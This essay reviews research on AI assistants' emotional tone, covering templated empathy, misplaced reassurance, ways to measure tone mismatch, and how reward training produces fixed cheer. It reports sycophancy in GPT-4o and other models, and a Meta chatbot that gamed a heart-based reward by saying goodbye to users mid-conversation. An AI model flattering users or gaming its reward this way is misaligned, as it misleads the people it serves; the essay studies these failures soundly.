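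The annotators also chose which of the two replies offered more emotional relief. For mild concerns, they preferred the model's reply 65.8% of the time. For severe concerns, they preferred the human reply in 50.1% of cases and the model's in only 1.6%. Another 11.2% were ties, and in 21.3% neither reply helped. These four shares add up to only 84.2%, so the 1.6% could be far too low. Even if the model's reply was preferred in all the missing cases, the human replies would still be well ahead for severe concerns. These choices came from paid annotators, so they don't show whether the people who wrote the posts felt better.

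### Is a template a fault if readers like it?

Readers generally rate replies from models as more empathic than replies from people. In the template study, 500 people rated replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and each model's replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews with similar results. In one, all 19 comparisons favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did.

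A model's replies may help people cope as well as sound kind. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment. Participants felt more heard after reading a model's reply than after reading one from a human expert or non-expert. They also felt better able to cope, by more than a standard deviation in both comparisons.

The template may not be a problem, since plenty of good communication follows a formula, such as the SPIKES protocol. Some of the people with psychology training also wrote replies that fit the template, perhaps because their training taught something like it. Gueorguieva and colleagues say they are describing the template, not condemning it, and suggest that many people could learn from models how to be more empathic.

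SPIKES, however, depends on the patient's answers. The template has no place for questions, so a model that follows it has to guess how the person feels from the first message before offering comfort.

The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the template study, each person read between four and eight replies, all to problems that strangers had posted. Someone who confides in an assistant every week sees the formula far more often. People also rate the same reply as less empathic when told an AI wrote it, and users of an assistant already know its replies come from an AI.

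Readers don't reliably notice when a supportive reply endorses the user's account of events. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate replies that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote by default, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend's replies more often endorsed the user's account of what happened and who was to blame, which is risky if that account is wrong. But the adults rated all three versions about equally helpful. Even with a checklist, they missed 40% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified.

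The template is hardly a fault in a single reply to a distressed person. It becomes a fault when the person isn't distressed, when the assistant needed to ask something first, or when the user has heard the same words so often that they no longer mean much.

### The same validation in every turn

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined longer conversations. In its first study, 29 Koreans aged 19 to 28 each discussed 33 personal questions with GPT-4o. The questions came from a well-known psychology procedure for making strangers feel close, and they became more intimate over three stages of about 15 minutes. GPT-4o also answered the questions, with a personality the researchers had made similar to the participant's, opposite to it or neutral.

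In interviews afterwards, participants often called GPT-4o's sympathy generic. One said it was "just picking keywords from what I said" and returning surface-level empathy. Another was disappointed that it seemed to agree with everything. Each reply looked fine on its own because it acknowledged, validated or reflected what the participant had said. Participants noticed the problem only when they kept getting the same validation regardless of what they shared.

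In one exchange, a participant described becoming depressed while stuck at home during the pandemic and then going through another difficult period. GPT-4o remarked on "quite a range of experiences", said it was glad that the participant was now enjoying club activities, and suggested moving on to the next question. The reply is too cheerful and expresses very little concern for someone who has just described being depressed.

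Few participants complained about too much positivity, including only one of the 13 whose model had a personality similar to their own. The more common complaint was that the sympathy felt hollow, which counting warm phrases wouldn't detect.

The study doesn't provide a rate, because Hong and colleagues don't report how many participants found the validation generic. It also had no human conversation partner for comparison, and a person working through a list of 33 questions might sound formulaic too. The list probably explains some of the abrupt endings, such as the repeated offer to move on. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may do better or worse.

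Despite their complaints, participants felt closer to the model with each stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of sharing personal things, which can make people feel close even when individual replies seem hollow. Without the interviews, the closeness scores would have made the conversations look successful.

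## How can the mismatch be measured?

Measuring a register mismatch takes two ratings, one of the feeling a situation warrants and one of the feeling the reply expresses. Most existing tools provide only the second. The test described here uses both, but it's an illustration, not an established benchmark. People disagree about these ratings, especially when the user is in serious distress, and any such test has to account for that.

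### Building a test from the savings question

An evaluator can start by writing several versions of one message that differ only in how good the facts are. In every version, a 66-year-old user withdraws €1,000 a month from savings. The savings are €84,000, €168,000, €252,000, €336,000 or €420,000, so they last 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 years. The user also mentions in every version that they have no pension, because raters who had to guess might imagine very different pensions.

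People who haven't seen any replies then rate the feeling each message warrants, from −3 (grave) to +3 (delighted). Some raters should be about the user's age, since a 25-year-old may not find the prospect of running out of money at 80 alarming.

The next step is to send each message to the assistant several times, each time in a new conversation, because its replies will vary. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues found that rerunning the same scenarios changed failure rates by 3 to 5 percentage points for sycophancy and by 4 to 11 for how well models acknowledged users' feelings. Researchers should also report whether they used a chat interface or a developer API, because the choice can affect the replies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two.

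Finally, trained annotators or a model judge rate the feeling each reply expresses. They need to see the question, because "the money would run out when you're 73" conveys concern without emotional words. They shouldn't see the ratings of what feeling was warranted. They should also rate feelings about the savings separately from praise or comfort for the user, perhaps using the Appraisal framework. Otherwise a reply that is grave about the money and effusive about the user could average out as neutral.

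The user is calm in all five versions, so any reply that says "take a breath" is offering unwarranted comfort. A second set of messages could keep the savings at €84,000 and vary only how frightened the user sounds. Replies should offer more comfort as the user sounds more frightened in that set, and little comfort throughout the first.

### The mean gap and the slope

The mean signed gap is the average of expressed affect minus warranted affect. A positive gap means the replies are too positive overall, and a negative gap means they are too grave. The slope is how much expressed affect rises, on average, when warranted affect rises by one point, so it measures contingency. An ideal assistant has a gap of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the assistant exaggerates the difference between good and bad news.

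The scores below for two assistants are invented. Seven years warrants −2 instead of the −1 in the original example because this user has no pension.

| Money lasts | Age when it runs out | Warranted | Cheerful assistant | Its gap | Neutral assistant | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 73 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 years | 80 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 years | 87 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
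| 28 years | 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 35 years | 101 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Mean** | | **0** | **1.2** | **1.2** | **0** | **0** |

The cheerful assistant's slope takes three steps to calculate:

1. Multiply each warranted score by the expressed score beside it and add the results: −2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 2.
2. Square each warranted score and add the results: 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.
3. Divide the first total by the second: 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

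This shortcut works because the warranted scores average zero. With other scores, subtract the average from each set first.

The cheerful assistant is 1.2 points too positive on average, and its tone rises by only 0.2 points for each point it should rise (a slope of 0.2). The neutral assistant has a mean gap of 0, but its slope is also 0 because it uses the same tone with every user. The mean gap alone can therefore be misleading, and so can the slope alone, because an assistant that was always exactly one point too positive would have a perfect slope of 1.

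Both measures can still miss errors that cancel out. Replies scored −1, −2, 0, 0 and 3 have a gap of 0 and a slope of 1, although four of the five are off by a point. Researchers should also report the average size of the gap regardless of direction, which here is 0.8. They would also need to test many topics besides savings, such as exam marks and medical test results, since an assistant might handle money well and illness badly.

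### Scores that look only at the reply

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from different models, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort replies into five categories of tone to study how tone affects votes. It instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the content was good or bad news. That makes sense for isolating style, but the labels can't show whether the tone was warranted.

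The categories wouldn't work well for the savings test either. "Negative" covers replies that are dismissive, critical or frustrated, and "very negative" adds anger and sarcasm. A kind, sober reply about running out of money at 73 fits neither description, so it would probably count as neutral, as would the reply "84 months (7 years)."

*HumT DumT* (2025) introduced SocioT Warmth, a score that measures something closer to affection. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a reply's words are after a warm opening like "My friend said" and after a cold one like "The stranger said". Other warm openings mention a lover, a mentor or an idol, and other cold ones mention an enemy, an examiner or a dictator. The score is the logarithm of the warm likelihood minus the logarithm of the cold one, so a higher score means the reply sounds more like something a friend would say.

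Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used SocioT Warmth to confirm that training had made five models warmer. This was reasonable because they were checking whether the tone had changed, not whether it was fitting. But the score depends only on the reply, so "What a wonderful cushion!" gets the same score whether the user's savings will last two years or 40. Congratulations and condolences could also both score as warm.

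Almajed and ALdayel tried to detect incongruent positivity directly by training several classifiers on their labelled Reddit replies. The best classifier combined two language models, DeBERTa and MentalBERT. Its macro F1, the average of its F-scores for the four labels (dismissive, minimising, unrealistic and none), was 0.52. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.17.

The error rates are worse than 0.52 suggests. The classifier labelled 89% of the replies that weren't minimising as minimising, and 92% of the faulty replies as having no fault. It must therefore have given at least 80% of replies both of these contradictory labels. It also missed 60% of the dismissive replies. These errors make it of little use for counting faults in an assistant's replies.

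Searching for particular phrases is simpler but misses many cases. Hong and colleagues compared their list of agreement phrases, such as "exactly" and "I agree", with human labels on 200 of GPT-4o's replies. The list missed 51 cases that people had labelled as agreement and flagged nine that they had not.

A more sophisticated score may still fail to match what users experienced. In Hong and colleagues' second study, 53 new participants talked to GPT-4o, and the researchers applied an existing empathy metric to 29 participants' conversations. The metric scores individual replies for emotional reaction, interpretation, exploration and overall empathy. In interviews, 20 of the 29 had described the model's empathy as hollow, overly positive or unconditional. The researchers classed the other nine accounts as calibrated.

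The metric did not distinguish between the two groups. The median score for overall empathy was 0.303 among those who complained and 0.313 among those who didn't, and none of the four scores differed significantly (all p ≥ 0.334). With only nine people in one group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the metric scored English translations of Korean. The result is a good reason to check such scores against users' own accounts, though it doesn't prove that the metric is useless.

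### What the benchmarks miss

Tests of emotional support mostly measure whether a reply contains enough of it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines four schemes for rating supportive conversations, all of them about personal difficulties. Most of the schemes' 21 questions measure how much of something desirable a reply offers, such as warmth or understanding. The newest scheme, Lend an Ear, also covers faults, including dismissing someone's emotions and giving unsolicited advice. But none of the questions covers whether a reply was more comforting than it needed to be, so the soothing reply about savings might score well.

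Benchmarks of social sycophancy test for excess instead. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as preserving a user's "face", or desired self-image, too much. It checks replies for emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing, among other behaviours. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and preserved users' face far more often than people did. The human comparison gives a rough idea of what is normal, but people can be too cold, so it doesn't establish what reply each user's situation warranted.

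Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether *ELEPHANT* can separate kindness from flattery. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening. One reply in each pair then reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. The validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote 200 deliberately cold replies, full of commands and with no sympathy. The validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of these, which counts as an excellent result, but their own judge found that 56.5% failed to respond properly to what the user had shared. They accept that the scorers detect their target features. However, a developer who tried to minimise the scores would end up with a cold assistant.

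One component of *ELEPHANT* resembles a minimal pair. It presents the same conflict from each side and checks whether the model tells both people they were right. This measures whose side the model takes, but the same design could test whether the sympathy in its replies depends on who is asking.

In the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simulated user sends five messages, adapting each to the assistant's last reply. A judge then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user shared without inventing feelings, exaggerating them or overriding the user's choices. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the relevant scenarios. Seven of them failed on validation in no more than 5.5%. The eighth, Grok 4.6, failed on validation in 26.4% but had the lowest rate of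 sycophancy, so it would have ranked first on a test of sycophancy alone.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failures and tended to keep the harder ones. The validation score also doesn't distinguish a reply that ignores a user's fear from one that exaggerates it, since both fail, although the judge notes which rule each reply broke. Because the scenarios differ in many ways at once, researchers can't use them to calculate a slope.

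### When raters disagree

Cohen's kappa (κ) is another measure of agreement, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures below aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and scales differ.

| What people judged | Who is compared | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent positivity, mild concerns (Almajed and ALdayel) | Two annotators | 0.88 |
| Incongruent positivity, severe concerns (Almajed and ALdayel) | Two annotators | 0.31 |
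| 21 questions about empathic communication (Kumar and colleagues) | Three experts with each other | 0.58 (median) |
| The same 21 questions (Kumar and colleagues) | Experts and paid online workers | 0.33 (median) |
| Sycophancy (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Three annotators with each other | 0.60 |
| Calibrated validation (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Three annotators with each other | 0.61 |

Agreement on incongruent positivity was very high for posts about relationships and everyday advice but far lower for posts about grief and stress. This is a problem because misplaced reassurance probably does more harm to a grieving person than to someone asking for dating advice.

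Kappa can be low even when two annotators agree most of the time, because if nearly every reply deserves the same label, they would often agree by chance. But Almajed and ALdayel also report that the overlap between the annotators' labels fell from 0.90 for mild concerns to 0.49 for severe ones, so the annotators did choose different labels.

Almajed and ALdayel attribute this to ambiguity in the severe cases, not random error by the annotators. They may be right, but agreement between two annotators can't show which explanation is correct. One way to find out is to have the same people rate the same replies again a month later. If raters contradict their own earlier answers, they are adding noise, but if they repeat those answers and still disagree with each other, they have different views about what a grieving person should hear.

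Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether a reply gave practical advice, and less well on whether it showed understanding. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but four online workers each gave it a different label, including "validating emotions".

The online workers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. But on six questions where the people seeking support had also rated the replies, the workers agreed with them more than the experts did (κ = 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings. Even so, an expert's judgement that a reply is good doesn't reliably predict how the recipient will feel about it.

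Adding raters reduces noise but doesn't resolve real differences of view. If half the raters think a message warrants −2 and half think it warrants +2, the average is 0, which none of them thinks is right. It would be better to publish the spread of ratings and count a reply as a mismatch only when it falls outside the range that most raters accept.

Some disagreements between raters affect the gap more than the slope. If one group rates every version of the savings question a point lower than another group, the mean gap changes by a point but the slope stays the same. Random errors in the warranted ratings are worse for the slope because they flatten it. If noise accounted for 30% of the variation in those ratings, even a perfectly contingent assistant would have a slope of only about 0.7. In the savings test, seven years is clearly worse news than 14, so a researcher can at least check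 without a panel whether the tone becomes more positive as the money lasts longer.

Disagreement also makes classifier scores hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues calculated F-scores for the experts themselves, which averaged 0.64 on a scheme with three rating levels but 0.32 on one with seven. An F-score of 0.52 therefore means little unless we know how well people do on the same task.

### Can a model judge the tone?

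Model judges are cheap, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with experts was 0.60. But on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, it was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. Dismissal is one of the main forms of incongruent positivity, so the judge was least reliable on a judgment that is especially important for measuring it.

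Newer judges may be better. Pulipaka and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the judge, and it agreed with a human annotator at 0.63 on sycophancy and 0.66 on validation in conversations set aside for testing. People had the most trouble consistently applying the rule against inventing or distorting a user's feelings, which the soothing savings reply breaks.

A judge that agrees with people may still share a bias with the assistant. If developers trained both on similar preference data, the judge may treat a friendly, upbeat tone as neutral. Suppose it scores every reply from the cheerful assistant one point too low. The scores become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the mean gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2, which looks nearly perfect. The slope remains 0.2, so it would still show how little the assistant's tone depends on the user's message. People can share the bias too, as when cancer patients inferred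 compassion from better news.

The risk is most obvious when a model rates its own answers. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) compares the tone of prompts with the tone of ChatGPT's answers in a three-by-three table, which is similar to measuring a slope. But ChatGPT rated all 156 of its own answers immediately after writing them, and the researchers corrected fewer than five ratings. The researchers also instructed it to judge whether each answer took an affirmative or negative position on the question, which isn't the same as tone, since an answer like "Yes, you'll run out of money at 73" is affirmative but gives bad news.

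Changing the judge can also change the result. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval, a test of whether models change their answers when a user objects. GPT-4o judged 93 of 400 exchanges to be sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 of the same 400. Those exchanges were about mathematics and medicine, where the judge had a correct answer to compare against. Tone has no correct answer to compare against, so two judges could easily differ more.

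It would be sensible to include replies whose tone is already known. Pulipaka and colleagues did something similar with their 50 warm pairs, and their judge passed all the sound replies and failed 48 of the flattering ones. The flattery was blatant, though ("You are an incredible parent"), so the savings test would need subtler examples, such as a reply that differs only by the phrase "a full seven years". Using judges from several companies and having people check a sample of the scores would also help.

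### Why one reply isn't enough

Most of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the assistant's first reply. For each failed conversation, their judge quoted the sentence that showed the problem most clearly. Only 6% of the quoted sycophantic sentences came from the first reply, and only 1% did for the most severe failures. For failures to acknowledge feelings properly, more than a third of the quotes came from the first reply. Problems probably begin earlier in ordinary conversations than these figures suggest, because the simulated users were meant to apply pressure and the clearest failure isn't always the first.

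A good first impression can also fade. In their second study, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o revise its replies to sound more natural before participants saw them. After the first of three stages, these participants felt closer to the model than those in the first study had. By the third stage, the difference was no longer significant, and some participants complained of too much encouragement. A 15-minute test would have shown only the initial improvement.

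Researchers could extend the savings test to a conversation in which the facts change. The user might first learn that the money will last seven years, then remember a pension, then discover a large debt. The assistant should sound concerned, then relieved, then more concerned than before. Annotators could rate every reply and calculate the slope within that conversation. They should also read it from start to finish to catch repeated sympathy.

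## Why do assistants settle on a fixed positive tone?

The best-supported explanation is that people like cheerful replies somewhat more than plain ones, and training turns this modest preference into a habit. Meta demonstrated part of this on live users when rewarding heart reactions made its chatbot noticeably bubblier. Other causes probably contribute, including the human text that models learn from and companies' worries about users in distress, but there is less evidence for them. A full explanation has to cover both why the tone is positive and why it changes too little with the content, and some causes explain only one of these.

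### Human text and example replies

Models learn emotional language in pretraining. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting human writing requires some grasp of emotion, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Post-training then teaches the model to write as a particular character, the assistant. Developers can't specify how this character should react to everything, so the model relies on what it learned about people, who often respond to bad news with sympathy and good news with congratulations.

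This explains where the sympathetic phrases come from, but not why an assistant would use them with someone who only wanted a sum. Human writing also contains plenty of rudeness and indifference, so later training presumably favours kinder writing.

One possible cause is the example replies used in training. Ibrahim and colleagues made five models warmer by training them on warm replies, without any preference data, so examples alone can set a tone. Training on examples can also exaggerate a tone. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained on people's comments on essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments but in 41.5% of the trained model's. The model had copied the expressions without learning when to use them. If "Great question!" opened a fifth of the example replies, a trained model might well use it more often.

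Companies also give guidelines to the people who write and rate replies, and a guideline to be friendly would encourage writers to be cheerful and raters to favor cheerful replies. This is plausible but hard to check because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, commercial training practices vary and are opaque.

### What voters on Chatbot Arena prefer

Chatbot Arena's sentiment analysis (2025) offers the most direct evidence that people prefer cheer. It extends a method from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which tries to separate what a model says from how it says it. The site's usual ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which reply will win a vote. The method adds a term for style:

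log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (difference in style)

The original adjustment covered length, headers, bold text and lists, and length mattered most. The sentiment version adds emojis and the five tone labels. If cheerful replies win more often than the models' strengths predict, the tone term accounts for the extra wins, and the estimated strength of models that had been winning on tone falls. Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental ranked lower after this adjustment, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, ranked higher.

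Arena also counted how often each tone beat the others:

| Tone | Against | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. They lost even to very negative replies, and Arena suspects this is because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. If so, these voters preferred a tone that suited their request, which is some evidence that preferences depend on content at least sometimes.

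Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational. The 64% figure compares all very positive replies with all neutral ones, so it may partly reflect differences in length or model quality. Arena also found that positive tone kept its effect when the regression left out the formatting features, but this check is limited because the estimated effect of tone can then include the effect of length. A trial that randomised tone would show whether tone itself causes the preference. The closest parallel is the randomised trial in which cancer patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, but the message in that trial changed along with the tone.

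The tone labels also don't account for the user's message, so the win rates can't show whether voters still like cheerful replies when they have a serious problem, such as being about to run out of savings.

### How a modest preference becomes a near-constant tone

A 64% preference might seem to imply that 64% of replies will be cheerful, but training can go much further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for any trait that earns a higher reward. In the simplest case, where all cheerful replies earn one reward and all sober replies another, it reduces to this:

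new odds of cheer = old odds × e^(pressure × reward gap)

"Pressure" is how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring replies and away from its starting point. A reward model that has learned a 64% preference for cheerful replies scores them about 0.58 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.64 ÷ 0.36. Each unit of pressure therefore multiplies the odds of a cheerful reply by 1.78.

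Suppose a model begins with a fairly contingent tone. It is cheerful in 20% of replies to bad news and 80% of replies to good news. (These starting rates are invented, and the table assumes that raters prefer cheer by 64% to 36% whatever the news.)

| Pressure | Cheerful about bad news | Cheerful about good news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60.0 points |
| 1 | 30.8% | 87.7% | 56.9 points |
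| 5 | 81.6% | 98.6% | 17.0 points |
| 10 | 98.7% | 99.9% | 1.2 points |

At a pressure of 10, the model is cheerful to nearly everyone and its tone is barely contingent on the user, although no rater asked for that. These pressures aren't extreme, since *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested settings from 0.5 to 20 on a comparable scale. Real training only approximates the formula, though, because reward models learn from limited data and the optimisation is imperfect.

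The result depends on the assumption about bad news. If raters preferred the sober reply to bad news by the same 64%, then at a pressure of 5 the model would be cheerful about bad news only 1% of the time. Optimisation can therefore produce either a fixed tone or one that fits the news, depending on whether the rewarded tone changes with the news.

Shapira and colleagues tested this two-way effect on sycophancy. They took many questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers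 measured agreement with errors rather than cheerful tone.

They also suggest that raters might reward support because it feels kinder to the user, or because the raters share the user's mistake. They predict that companies' models will be more sycophantic if the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, which would be practical to test.

### A preference for familiar wording

Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The paper measured familiarity by how probable each reply was according to a model that had only been pretrained. More probable replies tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and this held for both models used to measure probability.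 Familiar text may also be clearer, and matching replies on correctness doesn't rule out clarity as the reason for the higher ratings.

Their mathematics shows how this would narrow a model's output. When several replies are equally good, training raises each reply's probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the model originally used one opening 60% of the time and another 40%, a power of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and a power of 5 to 88% and 12%.

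A preference for the familiar explains why assistants sound alike, but not why they sound positive. If most people answered questions about savings soberly, the same preference would make an assistant uniformly sober. It may better explain templated empathy, since paraphrasing a person's trouble and validating the feeling is a very familiar way to begin.

Preference training may cause more of this narrowing than training on example replies does. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research by Liu in which preference training reduced variety, while training on examples preserved it. The essay comments show that training on examples can still make a model overuse a particular move.

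### Reward models and model judges

A reward model may learn a cruder rule than the one people follow. Suppose raters like exclamation marks in replies to good news and dislike them in replies to bad news, but the training data contains much more good news. A reward model that always scored exclamation marks highly would still predict most of the ratings.

Small amounts of data can teach such a rule. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people and GPT-4 both preferred exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In a controlled experiment, it also found that a reward model went from preferring replies with lists 51% of the time to 77.5% after examples favouring lists were added, though these made up only 0.7% of the data. The experiment didn't test tone, but there's no obvious reason why a preference for cheerful replies would be harder to learn. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated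 Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models can prefer exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and *BiasReducer* (2026) lists emojis and exclamation marks as a bias to correct, separately from sycophancy.

Automated scoring can introduce a preference that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of language models acting as judges. People chose sycophantic replies about 50% of the time, showing no clear preference, while the models chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. A company that replaced human raters with such models could get a more flattering assistant than its users wanted.

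Earlier assistants may also influence the tone of later ones. Developers often train reward models on replies that other models wrote, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models may score familiar models' styles more highly. On average, style was associated with only about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked replies, but the figure was 4% to 16% for individual models. This preference could help a cheerful style persist, although it's too small on average to be the main cause.

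### Hearts and thumbs

Meta ran the strongest experiment on tone. Users of its chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of an assistant based on Llama 3. The training reward gave helpfulness and safety the same weights in all three versions and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version handled at least a million prompts.

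| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Most visibly, the tone became "more positive and bubbly". A sentiment classifier also rated the replies as more positive, and they contained more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts.

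In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline and moderate versions both sympathised, but the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The moderate version ended with something close to premature reassurance, telling the user that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, apparently because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending. Rewarding hearts therefore discouraged the questions that would help an assistant find out which feeling is warranted.

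The same pattern led to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Past messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished talking.

Since the versions differed only in one weight, the experiment shows that rewarding hearts made this assistant's tone more positive. Han and colleagues hypothesize that the tone caused the extra hearts, but the experiment doesn't show this. They also didn't compare replies to good and bad news, so we can't tell whether the tone came to depend less on the news. The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A small and possibly unusual set of reactions therefore changed the tone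 for everyone, including people asking about practical matters such as pensions.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is better known but harder to interpret. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account described a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

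OpenAI's checks failed to stop the launch. Its automated evaluations generally showed good results, but none of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off or worried about its tone and style, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

User approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch. OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its trials of new models, so those trials were poorly suited to catching a fault that users enjoyed. Training on these ratings is a suspected but unproven cause of the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings.

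### Written personas and caution about distress

Companies also write instructions for how an assistant should behave, and these can change its tone. GPT-5.6 Luna's tone changed when researchers told it to act as a therapist. OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce much of the harm from the GPT-4o update before it had finished restoring the old model.

Written personas are a less certain cause of the default cheer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. The rewards seem to have outweighed the written rule in that case.

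Caution about distressed users could also produce a fixed soothing tone. An assistant often can't tell who is distressed, and a company may consider it much worse to miss someone in trouble than to irritate someone who is fine. Suppose one in 100 people asking about savings is secretly desperate, and the company considers missing that person 200 times as bad as annoying a calm user. Soothing everybody annoys 99 users, while soothing nobody is as bad as annoying 200. It is therefore rational for the company to soothe everybody, even though the reply doesn't suit 99 of the 100 users.

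This would explain "take a breath" better than it explains "Great question!", but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI tests its models' answers on suicide and health, and after the GPT-4o episode it promised to take great care over personal advice, but no experiment connects these precautions to an unwarranted soothing tone. Phrases that look cautious can also have other causes. At Meta, the version that offered the unhappy user a list of resources had the same safety weight as the baseline and differed only in its reward for hearts.

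### Emotion vectors inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for the origins of emotional tone inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They searched for emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. The method had four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, spread over 100 topics. Each story had to convey the emotion without naming it.
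2. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion, skipping the opening of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

A vector is active when the model's internal activity points in its direction. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything.

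They then wrote 12 messages that implied different emotions and measured the vectors just before the model began its reply. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, whether the user was celebrating a daughter's first steps, drinking tea in the rain or hearing someone break into their apartment. A kind reply would suit most of these people, so this isn't necessarily a mismatch.

A second set of eight messages is more revealing because it included a complaint about writing a boring sales report and a remark that honey never spoils. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was substantially more active at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as preparation for a caring response regardless of the emotion the user expresses. The emotions active at the start of the reply predicted those active during it (a correlation of 0.87). In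 another example, the "happy" vector was strongly active on the words "Great question!" in a reply to someone who wanted to take up running again.

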